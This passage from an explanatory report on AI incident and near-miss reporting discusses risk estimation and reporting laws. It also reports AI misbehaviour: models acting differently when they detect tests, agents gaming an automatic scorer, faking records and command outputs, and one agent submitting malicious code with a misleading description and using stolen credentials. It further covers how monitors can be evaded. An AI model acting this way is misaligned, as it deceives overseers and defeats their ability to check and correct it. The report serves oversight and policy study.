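All these difficulties are harder to handle because an AI system may behave differently when it is being watched. A system that behaves well when it detects a test and dangerously at other times could cause a catastrophe without any recorded precursor. Such catastrophes would count toward u, the rate of catastrophes from unrecorded pathways, about which near misses provide no evidence.

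Suppose that a dangerous system misbehaves only when it fails to recognise a test, which happens once in 1,000 test runs on average. It would have an 89% chance of causing no incidents in 122 test runs. A version that was worse at recognising tests would cause more incidents in testing, but might well be safer because its developers would have more warning.

Training against visible incidents could make the problem worse. Suppose that retraining reduces the number of incidents from 80 per 1,000 test runs to 4. The model may have lost most of its tendency to misbehave, or it may have learned to misbehave only where monitors are unlikely to notice. If both explanations predict 4 incidents per 1,000 runs, a developer who gave the second explanation a 10% chance before seeing the drop should still give it a 10% chance afterwards.

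One contributor to the forum discussion makes a related argument about models that write out their reasoning before acting. If training rewards a model for completing tasks and penalises it for cheating that shows in its reasoning, the best strategy is to cheat without revealing it in the reasoning. The contributor thinks that other forms of training, such as a separate phase that rewards only readable reasoning, carry less of this risk.

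Some evidence suggests that AI agents can recognise tests. In April, AISI reported that an agent running in an isolated environment had worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of its research history, despite initial countermeasures. An agent that can do this could probably tell that it was being tested. The report does not show that the agent changed its behaviour as a result.

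In the July attack, agents adapted to the checks they expected. They had quickly worked out how to generate correct answers for any ExploitGym task, but they wrongly assumed the scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. Many of them therefore looked for ways to alter or fake those records. They knew they were being tested but still misbehaved and tried to hide it.

They left plenty of evidence, however. OpenAI found that the models described their attempts at deception very openly in their reasoning, and were mostly trying to mislead the automatic scorer rather than human reviewers. Greenblatt also reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. One of the worst exceptions was an agent that submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

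Some of the attempts to falsify records succeeded. More than 7% of the agent records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false outputs, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had actually run another. All were small tests and easy to notice. But OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may refer to different kinds of tampering, since Greenblatt also saw no successful changes to the original records after the fact.

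These traces are good evidence that present models often fail to hide what they do, and developers can use them to study attempts at concealment before such attempts become effective. They are much weaker evidence that no hidden misbehaviour exists, because investigators can only count what they find. AI investigators may also be too lenient. In one case quoted in the forum discussion, an AI system analysing the records did not make clear that an agent's use of stolen credentials and a false description was malicious.

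A developer could learn more from tests that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, and from a separate monitor whose findings never influence training. If visible incidents fell after retraining and the separate monitor recorded an equal drop, it would become less likely that the model had merely learned to avoid the usual monitors.

### Whether anyone can defend a probability

METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers. The investigators would ask what motivated the AI's behaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced it. Other industries already treat near misses this way. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that international aviation rules require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, and that banking rules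 treat near-miss data as an input to risk management.

None of this requires an estimate of p. The six earlier events in OpenAI's record would have justified stronger isolation of its agents regardless of the chance of catastrophe, just as one near miss was enough to identify the mountain near Dulles as a hazard.

Probabilistic risk assessment makes a stronger claim, because it puts a number on each step. Its supporters can point to the *Reactor Safety Study*, which was published in 1975, before any American commercial reactor had an accident like Three Mile Island. Anyone who decides to run agents also makes an assumption about p, the chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe, even if they never state it. Suppose that a developer expects 100 incidents a year and will accept at most a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of catastrophe. Then p must be at most about one in a million. Writing this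 down shows how much the developer is assuming about its barriers, and which ones it most needs to test.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that, for loss of control, "every stage of this pipeline breaks down". Analysts have no agreed steps to assign probabilities to, no past catastrophes to learn from, and no mature tests of how likely models are to misbehave. Harmless incidents could not show that p is as low as one in a million, because that would take about 3 million of them under unchanged conditions. Expert judgement could fill the gap, but nuclear power experts disagreed by a factor of about 100 over the Browns Ferry fire, even though they had a real plant to study.

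For now, the sceptics have the better case on loss of control. The nuclear engineers of 1975 had no record of accidents, but they could calculate the heat in a reactor core and measure how often pumps failed. AI developers have no equivalent way to predict how an agent will behave in a new situation. For narrower outcomes, such as an agent in a fixed environment deleting a company's data, developers can test the barriers, and estimating p looks achievable.

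Abraham and colleagues propose an alternative in which a panel of experts uses incident data to place each type of harm in one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion and unmitigated", without claiming to know the exact risk. This could help regulators decide when to act on common harms. But a catastrophe that has never happened would be in the first phase, "no evidenced occurrence", whether its annual probability was 1 in 10 or 1 in a million.

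### What developers have to report

Legislators have so far concentrated on harm that has already happened. Sidhu and colleagues compared the main reporting rules.

| Rule | Events that developers must report | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Not included |
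| California's SB 53 | Certain events that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception by a model against its developer | Only the deception clause |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same events as in California | Only the deception clause |

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers who sign it should report serious incidents under the Act.

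California's deception clause applies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit such behaviour. It is debatable whether the clause covers the July attack. The agents tried to deceive their developer's scorer during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking skill rather than deception. The clause does not seem to cover AISI's ten runs, in which the agents targeted outsiders.

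Gomez and colleagues also point out that neither the EU Act nor SB 53 requires companies to combine related minor events. European rules for financial firms do require this when computer incidents share a root cause. A similar rule for AI might have led OpenAI to assess the events of May, June and early July together.

Gomez and colleagues also designed a set of reporting criteria that includes near misses, and tried it on ten cases. Seven met the criteria, but an alleged plot to use the poison ricin did not, even though they had labelled it a near miss. Criteria written to include near misses can therefore still exclude some.

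Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries on information available up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had relatively stable systems for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. If American nuclear plants had been required to report only core damage, the NRC would have learned of Three Mile Island but of almost none of the other 168 precursors that its analysts identified from 1969 to 1979.
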